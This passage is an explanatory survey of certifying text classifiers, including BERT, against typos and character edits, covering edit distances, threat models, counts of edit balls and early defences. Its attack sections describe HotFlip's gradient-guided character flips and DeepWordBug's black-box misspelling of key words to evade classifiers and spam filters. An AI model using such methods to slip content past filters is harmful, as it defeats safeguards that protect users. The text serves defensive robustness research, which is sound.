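# Certifying text models against typos and other character-level edits

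## Edit distance, typos and what a certificate promises

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. One such classifier labelled the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) swapped two neighbouring letters, so that "beautiful" became "beuatiful", and the label changed to negative. Dropping the "o" from "downbeat" instead had the same effect. Spammers have long used misspellings of this kind to get past filters while keeping their messages readable.

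A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same on every string in a stated set of altered inputs. For the review above and a limit of one edit, a certificate would rule out both of these failures and any other caused by a single edit, including edits nobody has thought to try. Testing against known attacks gives no such assurance, and defences that rely on testing alone have a poor record. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that attackers had broken the defences in six of the nine defence papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, months before the conference took place.

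### Strings, edits and Levenshtein distance

An alphabet is a finite set of characters, and a string is a finite sequence of characters from it. For ordinary text, the alphabet contains letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space. Four kinds of edit matter for typos. An insertion adds one character, a deletion removes one, a substitution replaces one character with another, and a swap (or transposition) exchanges two adjacent characters.

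The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It is named after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, whose paper *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* (1965) dealt with error-correcting codes. Many authors call it edit distance, though that name also covers measures that allow other sets of edits.

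A standard way to compute it is to fill in a table of distances between the beginnings of the two strings. Let C(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Turning i characters into an empty string takes i deletions, so C(i, 0) = i, and likewise C(0, j) = j. If the i-th and j-th characters agree, they cost nothing and C(i, j) = C(i−1, j−1). If they differ, then

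C(i, j) = 1 + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) },

where the three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. Navarro, in *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, works through "survey" and "surgery":

| | | s | u | r | g | e | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| u | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
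| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| v | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "v" and column "g" compares "surv" with "surg". The last characters differ. The cells above and to the left both hold 1 and the diagonal neighbour holds 0, so the entry is 1 plus the smallest of these, 1 + 0 = 1. The bottom right corner holds the edit distance between the full words, which is 2. The two edits are replacing "v" with "g" and inserting an "r" after the "e". One edit is not enough, because "surgery" is one letter longer than "survey", so that edit would have to be an insertion, which would leave the "v" in place.

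Swapping two different adjacent letters counts as two edits under the Levenshtein distance. "Beautiful" becomes "beuatiful" if one deletes the "a" and inserts it again after the "u". No single edit is enough, because an insertion or deletion would change the word's length and a substitution would fix only one of the two positions that differ. The Damerau distance (in full, Damerau–Levenshtein distance) counts a swap as one edit, so the two words are at distance 1. Frederick Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) described a program that assumed an unrecognised word contained one wrong, missing or extra letter or one transposition. According to Navarro, who cites Damerau for the figure, a single edit of one of these four kinds corrects 80% of misspellings.

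A certificate for all strings within Levenshtein distance 1 therefore does not cover the typo in "beuatiful", even though most people would call it one mistake. Covering it takes a certificate for distance 2. Each Damerau edit can be reproduced with at most two Levenshtein edits, so a proof for Levenshtein distance r covers Damerau distance r/2, rounded down. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proves 38.80% of test inputs both correctly classified and robust at distance 1, but only 13.93% at distance 2. Swaps are a small part of the edits that distance 2 adds, so a method that handled them separately might lose less certified accuracy.

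Software libraries implement two versions of the Damerau distance, which agree on single typos but can differ on longer sequences of edits. One version forbids further edits to a stretch of text that a swap has already changed, so the distance from "CA" to "ABC" is 3. The unrestricted version gives a distance of 2, because it can swap the letters to get "AC" and then insert "B" between them.

### Two threat models

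A threat model specifies what an attacker may do to an input. For a given text, it defines a perturbation set, which contains every changed version the attacker may use and normally the original text as well. Most work on typos uses one of two threat models.

Under a total budget, the attacker may make up to k edits anywhere in the text. The perturbation set is then an edit ball of radius k, the set of all strings within edit distance k of the input. Huang et al. and Abad Rocamora et al. both use this setup. An input's certified radius is the largest radius for which a method can prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball.

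Under a per-word budget, the attacker may put one typo in every word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) treats a sentence as a list of words x₁, …, x_L. Each word xᵢ has a set B(xᵢ) of permitted versions, and the attacker chooses a version of each word independently. The number of possible sentences is the product of the sizes of these sets, so it grows exponentially with sentence length. Ten words with 50 versions each give about 10¹⁷ sentences.

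Each budget allows edits that the other forbids. The film review at the start has nine words, so a per-word attacker may place nine typos in it, far more than a total budget of one or two allows. But a total budget of two edits allows "butiful" for "beautiful", which the per-word budget forbids because both deletions are in the same word. Under a total budget, a single deletion can also remove the space in "in its" and merge the two words, while the per-word attacker cannot merge or split words. Percentages obtained under the two threat models therefore cannot be compared, even on the same test data.

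Some experiments add restrictions meant to keep the text readable. Pruthi and colleagues allowed one or two edits per sentence, only to the inner letters of a word, and exempted stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words shorter than four letters. They relied on psycholinguistic findings that people can read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. A full edit ball has no such restrictions, so it contains "this film is now worth seeing" as a neighbour of "this film is not worth seeing", at distance 1. A certificate for that sentence would prove that the classifier gives both the same label, which is undesirable because they have opposite meanings. Larger radii include more such neighbours.

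A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because it is a proof about every string in the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the model, the certification method and the source of randomness, and who has unlimited computing power. The certificate may understate a model's robustness to real attackers, who can often query a classifier only a few times.

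### Four accuracies and their order

Four percentages describe how well a classifier f performs on a test set of texts x with correct labels y. B(x) is the perturbation set of x.

- Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs with f(x) = y.
- Robust accuracy is the share with f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).
- Attack accuracy is the share with f(a(x)) = y, where a(x) is the one string in B(x) that a particular search for bad inputs comes up with.
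- Certified accuracy is the share with f(x) = y for which a method also proves that f is constant on B(x). Some papers call it verified accuracy.

Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, and usually nobody can compute it directly because B(x) is too large. Attack accuracy is an upper bound on it, since a search may overlook a string that would have fooled the model. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since a method may fail to find a proof for an input that is in fact safe. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy as long as B(x) contains x itself. Attack accuracy stays at or below clean accuracy too, provided the attack leaves alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong; otherwise a lucky typo could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Under those conditions,

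certified ≤ robust ≤ attack ≤ clean.

Suppose a test set has ten sentences, with these results:

| Sentences | Unaltered text | Search for a bad string | Attempt at a proof | Actual behaviour on B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | finds none | succeeds | always correct |
| 5 | correct | finds none | fails | always correct |
| 6 | correct | finds none | fails | wrong on one rare typo |
| 7–9 | correct | finds one | fails | wrong on some strings |
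| 10 | wrong | not needed | succeeds | always wrong |

Clean accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy 60%, robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 40%. Sentence 10 has a certificate because its prediction never changes, but it doesn't count toward certified accuracy because the prediction is wrong. Without the last column, which would require an exhaustive check, an evaluator would know only that robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

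Whether two published figures can be soundly compared depends on whether each is an upper or a lower bound on robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues compute their system's robust accuracy exactly and report an average of 71.3% over six language-understanding tasks. A rival defence, which runs a typo corrector in front of the classifier, reached 35.3% against a simple greedy attack. Since 35.3% is an upper bound, the true gap is at least 36 percentage points. Two certified accuracies do not allow this kind of inference, because the lower figure may reflect either a weaker classifier or a looser proof about an equally good one.

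### Exact, conservative and probabilistic certificates

An exact method determines, for every input, whether the prediction is constant on the perturbation set or some string in the set changes it. The obvious way to do this is to try every string. Pruthi and colleagues did this for one edit, trying all the edits they allowed until one flipped the prediction, so their accuracy under attack equals the robust accuracy for that small perturbation set. For two edits, they kept the edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and searched only for a second one in the remaining words. That search can miss a damaging pair, so the resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues get exact answers for far larger sets by mapping each sentence to a coarser code, chosen so that all its misspelled versions share a few codes, and running the classifier on each of those codes.

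A conservative method either proves that the prediction stays constant or is inconclusive. Failure to find a proof is not evidence that a harmful typo exists. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for instance, use a deterministic calculation that divides the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score by an upper bound on how much one edit can change that gap. With a gap of 5 and a bound of 2, the quotient is 2.5, so the method certifies two edits for that pair of classes. Changing the prediction might actually take six edits if most edits change the gap by much less than the bound allows.

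Probabilistic certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Huang and colleagues build a classifier that randomly deletes characters (or bytes, in their malware experiments) from many copies of the input, classifies each shortened copy and takes a vote. Computing the exact vote share would require checking all 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns for an input of length n, so they use a random sample to calculate a lower confidence bound on the winning share. They then derive the certified radius from that bound. If the bound is too low to support the prediction, the classifier abstains.

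With an error rate, usually written α, of 0.05, an unlucky sample makes the estimated vote share too high in at most 5% of runs, and the certificate may then be false. When the estimate is sound, the proof covers every string in the edit ball, not just 95% of them. The chance of error adds up over many inputs, so a thousand certificates at α = 0.05 could include around 50 that rest on a bad estimate. The certificates are also conservative, because the proof uses little more than the vote share and has to hold for any underlying classifier that would produce it. They apply only to the vote, and the underlying classifier on its own may be as fragile as before.

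No certificate requires the correct label, so a deployed system can certify the text it receives. The original text is unknown, and an attacker may already have altered the received version. The certificate is still useful because Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions. If the received text has a certified radius of 2 and the attacker made at most two edits, the original would have received the same prediction.

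### What the models read

These definitions all concern strings of characters, but many classifiers do not take characters as input. A character-level model reads text one character at a time, so every edit changes its input. A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces unknown words with a common placeholder, so "beuatiful" and "beautifl" usually become the same input. Subword models such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, use a tokenizer to cut text into frequent character groups, and one typo can alter several of these groups at once. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, character-level and subword models were more vulnerable to misspellings than word-level models, although the team had expected them to cope better because they still receive part of the damaged word. An attacker on a word-level model can do little except turn informative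 words into the placeholder, while against the other two each insertion, deletion or swap produces a distinct input to try.

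## How many strings lie within a few edits, and when all can be checked

The number of altered inputs an attacker can make depends on the length of the text, the size of the alphabet and the edits allowed. Levenshtein's 1965–66 work on error-correcting codes already involved such counts. In a code that corrects one deletion, no two strings can become the same by losing one character each, so the size of the code depends on how many different strings each one can produce by losing a character. In certification, the count is the number of times a model must run to try every altered input.

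### One edit

A string of n characters over an alphabet of q symbols has n(q−1) strings one substitution away. Each of the n characters can be replaced with any of the q−1 other symbols, and no two substitutions give the same string.

An insertion puts one of q symbols into one of n+1 gaps, but some of these (n+1)q choices produce the same string. For example, inserting an "a" just before an existing "a" has the same effect as inserting it just after. Each result is counted exactly once if no symbol may be inserted directly before a copy of itself. That leaves q−1 choices in each of the n gaps that precede a character and all q choices at the end, for a total of n(q−1) + q, or (n+1)(q−1) + 1. These insertions all produce different strings, because the first position where the new string differs from the old one identifies the gap.

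Deletions depend on runs, which are unbroken stretches of one repeated character. Removing any character of a run gives the same string, and removing one from a different run gives a different string, so the number of distinct deletions equals the number of runs r. With the original string included, the edit ball of radius 1 contains

n(q−1) + (n+1)(q−1) + 1 + r + 1 = (2n+1)(q−1) + r + 2 strings.

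For "aab" over the two letters a and b, n = 3, q = 2 and r = 2, which gives 11:

- the original, aab
- three substitutions: bab, abb, aaa
- five insertions: aaab, aaba, aabb, abab, baab
- two deletions: ab, aa

One substitution can turn a text of 100 characters over 27 symbols (the lowercase letters and the space) into 2,600 different strings, one insertion into 2,627, and one deletion into at most 100. Counting the text itself, at most 5,328 strings therefore lie within one edit, and exactly that many do when no two neighbouring characters are equal.

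### Several edits

For t insertions, the number of distinct results is

Σ (n+t choose i)(q−1)^i, summed over i from 0 to t,

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, credit the formula to Levenshtein. Only the length of the original string appears in it.

*Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) gives a short proof that t insertions produce the same number of distinct strings from every original of length n. Reading the longer string from left to right, we match each character of the original to the first copy that appears. Any character skipped before a match must differ from the character sought, which leaves q−1 possibilities whatever that character is. Characters after the last match can be anything. Since the number is the same for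 every original, we can count the results for a string of n zeros, which is the easiest case. These are the strings of length n+t with at most t non-zero characters, which the sum counts directly. For example, over two letters, two insertions into either "aab" or "aaa" give 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 of the 32 strings of length five.

Deletions behave differently because the number of distinct results depends on how repetitive the string is. Removing two characters from "aaaa" always leaves "aa". Strings with the same length and number of runs (blocks of one repeated character) can also differ. Both "aaab" and "aabb" have four characters and two runs, but two deletions can turn "aaab" only into "aa" or "ab", while "aabb" can also become "bb". Levenshtein proved that a string with r runs has at least (r−t+1 choose t) and at most (r+t−1 choose t) distinct results after t deletions.

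Later work narrowed this range. For two-letter alphabets, Liron and Langberg showed in *A characterization of the number of subsequences obtained via the deletion channel* (2012) that, among strings with the same length and number of runs, the count is smallest when every run except the first or last has length one, as in "aaab", and largest when all runs are equally long, as in "aabb". Li, Wang and Fu extended both bounds to larger alphabets in *On the Number of Subsequences in the Nonbinary Deletion Channel* (2026). With more letters, the count also depends on which letters the string contains. For example, two deletions from "aba" leave "a" or "b", while two from "abc" leave any of three letters. Their upper bound is exact when the number of runs divides the length.

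A full edit ball mixes insertions, deletions and substitutions, and exact sizes are known for only a few mixtures. Bar-Lev and colleagues studied one deletion combined with one insertion, which keeps the length the same. For alphabets of at least three symbols, they found that the number of resulting strings is largest when any three consecutive characters are all different. A 100-character string of that kind over 27 symbols has 259,902 resulting strings, including itself. *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius* (2025) generalizes this finding to edits that delete and insert a block of adjacent characters. For larger numbers of edits, Bar-Lev and colleagues write that "not much is known" about the distance they study, which leaves out substitutions.

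Bounds are enough to judge whether checking is feasible. Pi and Zhang proved that t insertions, s deletions and at most p substitutions always produce at least

Σ (n+t−s choose i)(q−1)^i strings, summed over i from 0 to t+p.

For 100 characters over 27 symbols and two edits, this gives at least 3,348,801 strings of length 100 and 3,416,427 of length 101. Two insertions add exactly 3,484,729 of length 102, so the ball of radius 2 has more than 10.2 million members. It has fewer than 28.7 million, because each of the at most 5,328 strings within one edit has at most 5,381 strings within one edit of itself. The upper figure counts most strings at least twice, because the order of the edits doesn't affect the result. Bilardi and Schimd (2022) explain this in *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* by observing that a shortest sequence of edits touches each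 character at most once.

### Sizes in certification papers

Experiments on certification involve longer texts, larger alphabets or more edits. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the user specify which edits an attacker may make and how often, and counted the strings that some specifications allow. The table lists their counts with those of other teams. SST-2 is a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

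| Permitted edits | Text | Strings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| one edit of any kind | SST-2, largest set | 33,742 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| one edit of any kind | AG-News, largest set | 85,686 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| up to four deletions and two substitutions by neighbouring keys | first 30 of 300 characters | 7,499,469 | Zhang and colleagues |
| up to four deletions and one substitution by a neighbouring key | all 300 characters | 20,252,321,116 | Zhang and colleagues |
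| one typo in every word, outer letters fixed | "the movie was miserable" | 431,842,320 | Jones and colleagues |
| one typo in every word, outer letters fixed | SST-2, average | about 10⁹⁷ | Jones and colleagues |
| 128 edits of any kind | program files, read as bytes | over 10³⁰⁸ | Huang and colleagues |

The sizes in the first two rows match the formula's predictions for ordinary texts. For example, with a 600-character text and a 70-symbol alphabet, the formula gives at most 83,471 strings. The sets are far smaller when the only edits allowed are substitutions by neighbouring keys. In experiments by Po-Sen Huang's team in 2019, the largest such sets contained 206 strings for SST-2 and 722 for AG-News.

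The figure for "the movie was miserable" also follows from the counts for one edit. Jones and colleagues allow one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of adjacent letters in each word, but fix its first and last letters. A word with m inner letters, no two neighbours equal, then has 25m substitutions, 25(m+1) + 1 insertions, m deletions and m−1 swaps. Including the unedited word, that makes 52m + 26 versions. "The" and "was" have 78 versions each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, so the sentence has 78 × 78 × 182 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions. At 182 versions per word, a sentence needs about 43 words to reach 10⁹⁷. Long sentences dominate an average of such numbers, so a typical review has far fewer versions than the average.

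For the program files, the number of ways to overwrite one fixed stretch of 128 bytes is enough to reach the figure in the table. Each byte can take 255 other values, and 255¹²⁸ is slightly more than 10³⁰⁸. Allowing other positions, insertions or deletions increases the count.

### Checking every string

Exhaustive checking runs the classifier on every string in the perturbation set, stopping if one changes the prediction. If none does, the result is an exact certificate. The method requires only that the classifier always give the same answer to the same string, so it works for models with subword tokenizers and for models that outsiders can query but not inspect. Checking may stop after a few strings if the input is fragile, but certifying a robust input requires running the classifier on the whole set.

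Zhang and colleagues used the method to measure robust accuracy, which they call exhaustive accuracy, and compared it with accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses a model's gradients to estimate which changes will do the most damage. Their conventionally trained character-level model for SST-2 classified 77.0% of unaltered reviews correctly. When up to one neighbouring key could be inserted and up to one character replaced by a neighbouring key, accuracy against HotFlip was 51.0%, but exhaustive accuracy was 24.4%. More than half of the reviews that the model classified correctly under HotFlip therefore had another altered version that it would misclassify.

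A better search can come much closer to the exhaustive result. On one of their AG-News models, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 62.20% accuracy at distance 1 against Charmer, an attack they had published the year before, and exhaustive checking gave 62.07%. At distance 2 the exhaustive check ran out of time. If one edit yields 85,686 strings, two yield roughly half the square of that number, or 3.7 billion for a single article. Robust accuracy at distance 2 is therefore known only to lie between the certified 13.93% and the 46.47% measured against Charmer.

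Researchers who want exact figures for several edits therefore restrict where the edits may fall. Zhang and colleagues allowed typos only in the first 30 or 35 characters of each AG-News article, so their exact results there do not cover later typos. On SST-2 they allowed edits anywhere, but at most one of each type. Jones and colleagues instead use their coarser codes to shrink the set that must be checked.

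### Hardness in the worst case

A cleverer algorithm might avoid trying every string, but probably no fast algorithm works for every neural network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying properties of networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, is NP-complete. People have studied many NP-complete problems for decades, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all, but most computer scientists think none exists. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A small network can evaluate such a formula, so finding an input that triggers a given output can be as hard as solving the formula.

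The theorem covers numerical inputs constrained by linear inequalities, so it does not directly apply to edit balls. The difficulty of checking an edit ball depends on the budget. With a fixed budget of k edits, the number of strings is at most a constant times (nq)^k, which is polynomial in the length of the text. Exhaustive checking then takes polynomial time if one run of the classifier does, so the problem cannot be NP-hard for a fixed k unless P = NP. This polynomial bound is little help in practice, since three edits to the 100-character text give about 25 billion strings.

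Exact certification becomes hard again when the budget grows with the text. If an attacker can put up to one typo in each word, each word can represent a variable that is true if the word has a typo and false if it is intact. A classifier can then output "spam" when these values satisfy a given formula and "not spam" otherwise. Its prediction is constant on the perturbation set exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula or every assignment does, and checking one assignment distinguishes these two cases. A fast exact method for all classifiers would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. The same construction works for a total budget of n edits, with one variable for each character and a rule that texts whose length differs from the original are "not spam".

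These results do not rule out fast methods for particular kinds of classifier, or methods that sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

### Edits that change the correct label

Some strings one edit apart need different labels, such as "this film is not worth seeing" and "this film is now worth seeing". A classifier that labels both correctly cannot be certified at distance 1 on either, even with unlimited computing power. An exact method would report both inputs as fragile, even though both labels are correct.

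More generally, suppose two texts with different correct labels are d edits apart and a classifier gets both right. No string can lie within the certified radius of both texts, because the classifier would have to give it both labels, so the two radii add up to at most d−1. For example, "yes" and "no" are three edits apart, so if a classifier has to tell them apart, one can have a certified radius of 2 only if the other has a radius of 0.

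A classifier that ignores such differences loses no certified accuracy unless the test set includes both texts. In one experiment on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a model with a heavy penalty on its sensitivity to edits. The model became almost constant, with 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy. Models trained with their recommended method had higher clean accuracy, between 62.8% and 66.6%, but at most 10.7% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy should therefore be read alongside clean accuracy, and preferably also the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

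Short texts are the most vulnerable, because a single word can decide the label and a few edits can replace it. With a budget of n edits, the ball around a text of n characters contains every text of at most n characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked every edit at distance 1, and their results are consistent with this pattern. On AG-News, the texts that passed averaged 248.4 characters and those that failed averaged 221.4. On SST-2 the averages were 109.5 and 93.2. The result is stronger evidence because longer texts have larger edit balls, and so more chances to fail. The team's explanation is that one edit probably changes the meaning of a long text less. The check did not distinguish failures where the meaning really changed from plain model errors.

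Restricting the edits removes some of these cases. If the outer letters of each word must stay in place, "not" can no longer become "now". But swapping two inner letters still turns "martial" into "marital", and a classifier that sorts articles by topic may need to treat those two words differently.

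## Character attacks and spelling correctors, 2017–2019

Three papers published between November 2017 and January 2018 showed that character-level models coped less well with misspellings than many researchers had expected in the mid-2010s. Researchers had expected them to cope well because such models still receive the undamaged letters of a misspelled word. Models built on characters or subwords also handled rare words and unfamiliar inflections well. Their developers seldom trained them on misspelled text and mostly hoped that ordinary training data would contain enough errors.

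### Noise in machine translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translated TED talks into English. They altered the source text at random rather than searching for the most harmful edits. One kind of noise swapped two inner letters in every word of at least four letters, another replaced one letter in each word with one from a neighbouring key, and a third shuffled all the letters of each word. They also collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners, and replaced every word for which they had a misspelling.

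The table gives their results for German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The system charCNN builds each word's representation from its characters, char2char works on characters throughout, and Nematus uses subwords.

| System | Clean text | Swaps | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
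| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Human errors did less damage partly because there were fewer of them. The team had misspellings for only about 40% of the words in the German test set and left the rest intact.

Spell checking recovered little of the loss. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German text and 18.6 on German text with human errors. Correcting the errors with the first suggestion from Google's spell checker raised the score to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered many possible inflected forms, the same correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

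Training on noisy text worked much better, but only for the noise used in training. After training on keyboard typos, the French charCNN scored 38.88 on keyboard typos but 10.56 on swaps, almost the same as the 10.52 it had scored on swaps without any noise training. A model trained on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and human errors scored at least 31 on every kind of noise tested, but the score on clean text fell from 42.54 to 36.97.

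No model trained only on artificial noise did well on human errors. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors by hand, they attributed 34% to the sound of the language and 32% to missing letters, neither of which their artificial noise imitated. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) had more success with a mixture of artificial noise that included insertions. Training on this mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to human errors, but made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy text from the web.

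### Searching for harmful edits

Random noise tests how well a model handles careless typing. An attacker can instead look for the few edits that do the most harm. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) proposed a fast way to find these edits when the attacker has full access to the model.

The method represents each character as a list of numbers with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 for all others. Let J be the model's loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Replacing symbol a with symbol b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by approximately

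∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two entries at that position. If the derivatives are 0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "P", the estimated increase from replacing "d" with "P" is 0.7. One run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the derivatives, give this estimate for every possible substitution. For the 100-character text in the previous section, that saves 2,600 separate runs. HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of substitutions, because all later characters in the word shift by one place. To combine several edits, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and extends each of them.

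The attack targeted a character-level classifier that sorted AG-News articles into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changed the classifier's label from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters and needed to change 4.18% on average, or about ten characters in an article of 240. When limited to substitutions, it succeeded on 98.16% of articles, reducing the classifier's accuracy from 91.73% to less than 2%.

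DeepWordBug, described by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, needs only the scores that a classifier returns. It first ranks the words by importance. One of its scoring rules replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" placeholder and records how far the predicted class's score falls. Another compares the score for the text from a given word onwards with the score for the text after that word. The attack then misspells the highest-ranked words, for example by turning "heart" into "herat", until it reaches its edit limit. The number of queries grows only linearly with the length of the text.

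Gao and colleagues ran the attack on eight datasets covering topics, reviews and spam, allowing up to 30 edits. On AG-News, a word-level model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% under the most damaging scoring rule, and a character-level model's fell from 90.0% to 30.8%. Across all eight datasets, the most damaging rule for each model cut accuracy by an average of 68% for the word-level model and 48% for the character-level model. These are relative losses, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%.

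The choice of words to misspell mattered a great deal. Misspelling random words left the word-level model with 89.3% accuracy on AG-News. But the attacker could make 30 edits in articles that average 41 words, enough to misspell nearly three quarters of the words. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to one or two typos.

### Why the first and last letters stay fixed

The rule that an attacker may change only the inner letters of a word goes back to Graham Rawlinson's unpublished doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976). From about 36 experiments on adults and children, he concluded that readers identify middle letters largely regardless of their position, and that larger units matter mainly at the beginnings and ends of words. He later recalled that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a page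 of text with jumbled inner letters.

The idea became famous in September 2003 through an internet text that credited it to "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claimed that only the first and last letters need to be in the right place. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there and called the claim "clearly wrong". He showed that some sentences jumbled by the same rule are very hard to read, including one in which "manslaughter" became "magltheuansr". The internet text was easy to read because many of its words were too short to change much, its letters mostly moved only a short distance, and none of its jumbled words spelled another real word.

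In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much transposed letters slow reading. Thirty students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when letters were transposed inside the longer content words, to 189 when the transpositions were at the ends of words, and to 163 when they were at the beginnings. Replacing letters slowed reading more. In an earlier experiment that the team cites, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem").

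These findings support treating inner swaps as mild edits, but give weaker support for keyboard substitutions, which the same rule usually allows. As Belinkov and Bisk point out, they also do not show that readers need the outer letters to stay in place. In masked priming experiments, people see a string of letters too briefly to notice it, and researchers measure whether it speeds up their response to a real word. *Masked Form Priming as a Function of Letter Position* found no special advantage for strings that kept the outer letters and changed the middle ones.

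Asking people to label the altered texts is a more direct test. Pruthi and colleagues did not let their attack change a word's first or last letter. They checked 50 reviews that the attack had caused a model to misclassify, and the sentiment was still clear in 48, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. HotFlip could change these outer letters but could not produce words already in the vocabulary. Its edits lowered the median accuracy of human readers only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Leaving the outer letters unchanged is thus a convenient way to keep text readable, but an attacker could change them and still be understood.

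### A word recognizer before the classifier

The main early defence restored the intended words before the text reached the classifier. It used a word recognizer from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016), which was modelled on the reading research. For each word, the recognizer receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between. "University" becomes an initial "U", a final "y" and, in between, two "i"s and one each of "n", "v", "e", "r", "s" and "t". A recurrent network, which processes the words of a sentence in order, then predicts the correct word for each position from a vocabulary of 10,000.

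The recognizer corrected 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.70% of those with an inserted letter and 85.74% of those with a missing one. Enchant, a widely used spell checker, corrected 57.15%, 88.54% and 37.01%. Missing letters are harder to correct because information is lost, so "mss" could come from "mess", "mass" or "miss". Apart from capitalization errors, most of the recognizer's remaining errors on jumbled words involved pairs such as "form" and "from", which have the same representation and can be told apart only by context.

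Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recognizer in front of several classifiers, including BERT. They trained it to restore film reviews in which they had swapped, deleted or inserted characters, or replaced them with neighbouring keys. This training needs no sentiment labels, so the same recognizer can be used with several classifiers.

Words outside the recognizer's vocabulary required a separate rule, known as a back-off. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

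- Pass-through hands the word to the classifier unchanged, including any typo.
- The neutral back-off replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in both classes.
- The background back-off consults a second recognizer with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

The background version made the fewest mistakes, with 6.9% of words wrong against 10.6% for the neutral one, yet the neutral version protected BERT better. To explain this, the team defined a recognizer's sensitivity as the average share of distinct outputs among all permitted misspellings of a sentence. If 20 misspellings lead to three different inputs for the classifier, the sensitivity is 3/20, or 15%. When sensitivity is low, an attacker has few options, even if some of the corrections are wrong. With all types of edit allowed, sensitivity for models like BERT was 30.3%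 with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. Sensitivity also depends on how many misspellings are possible. Five swaps that all lead to one output still give 20%, so it is safest to compare recognizers under the same attack.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews, in percent, when the attacker could use any of the four types of edit. The two-edit figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

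| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
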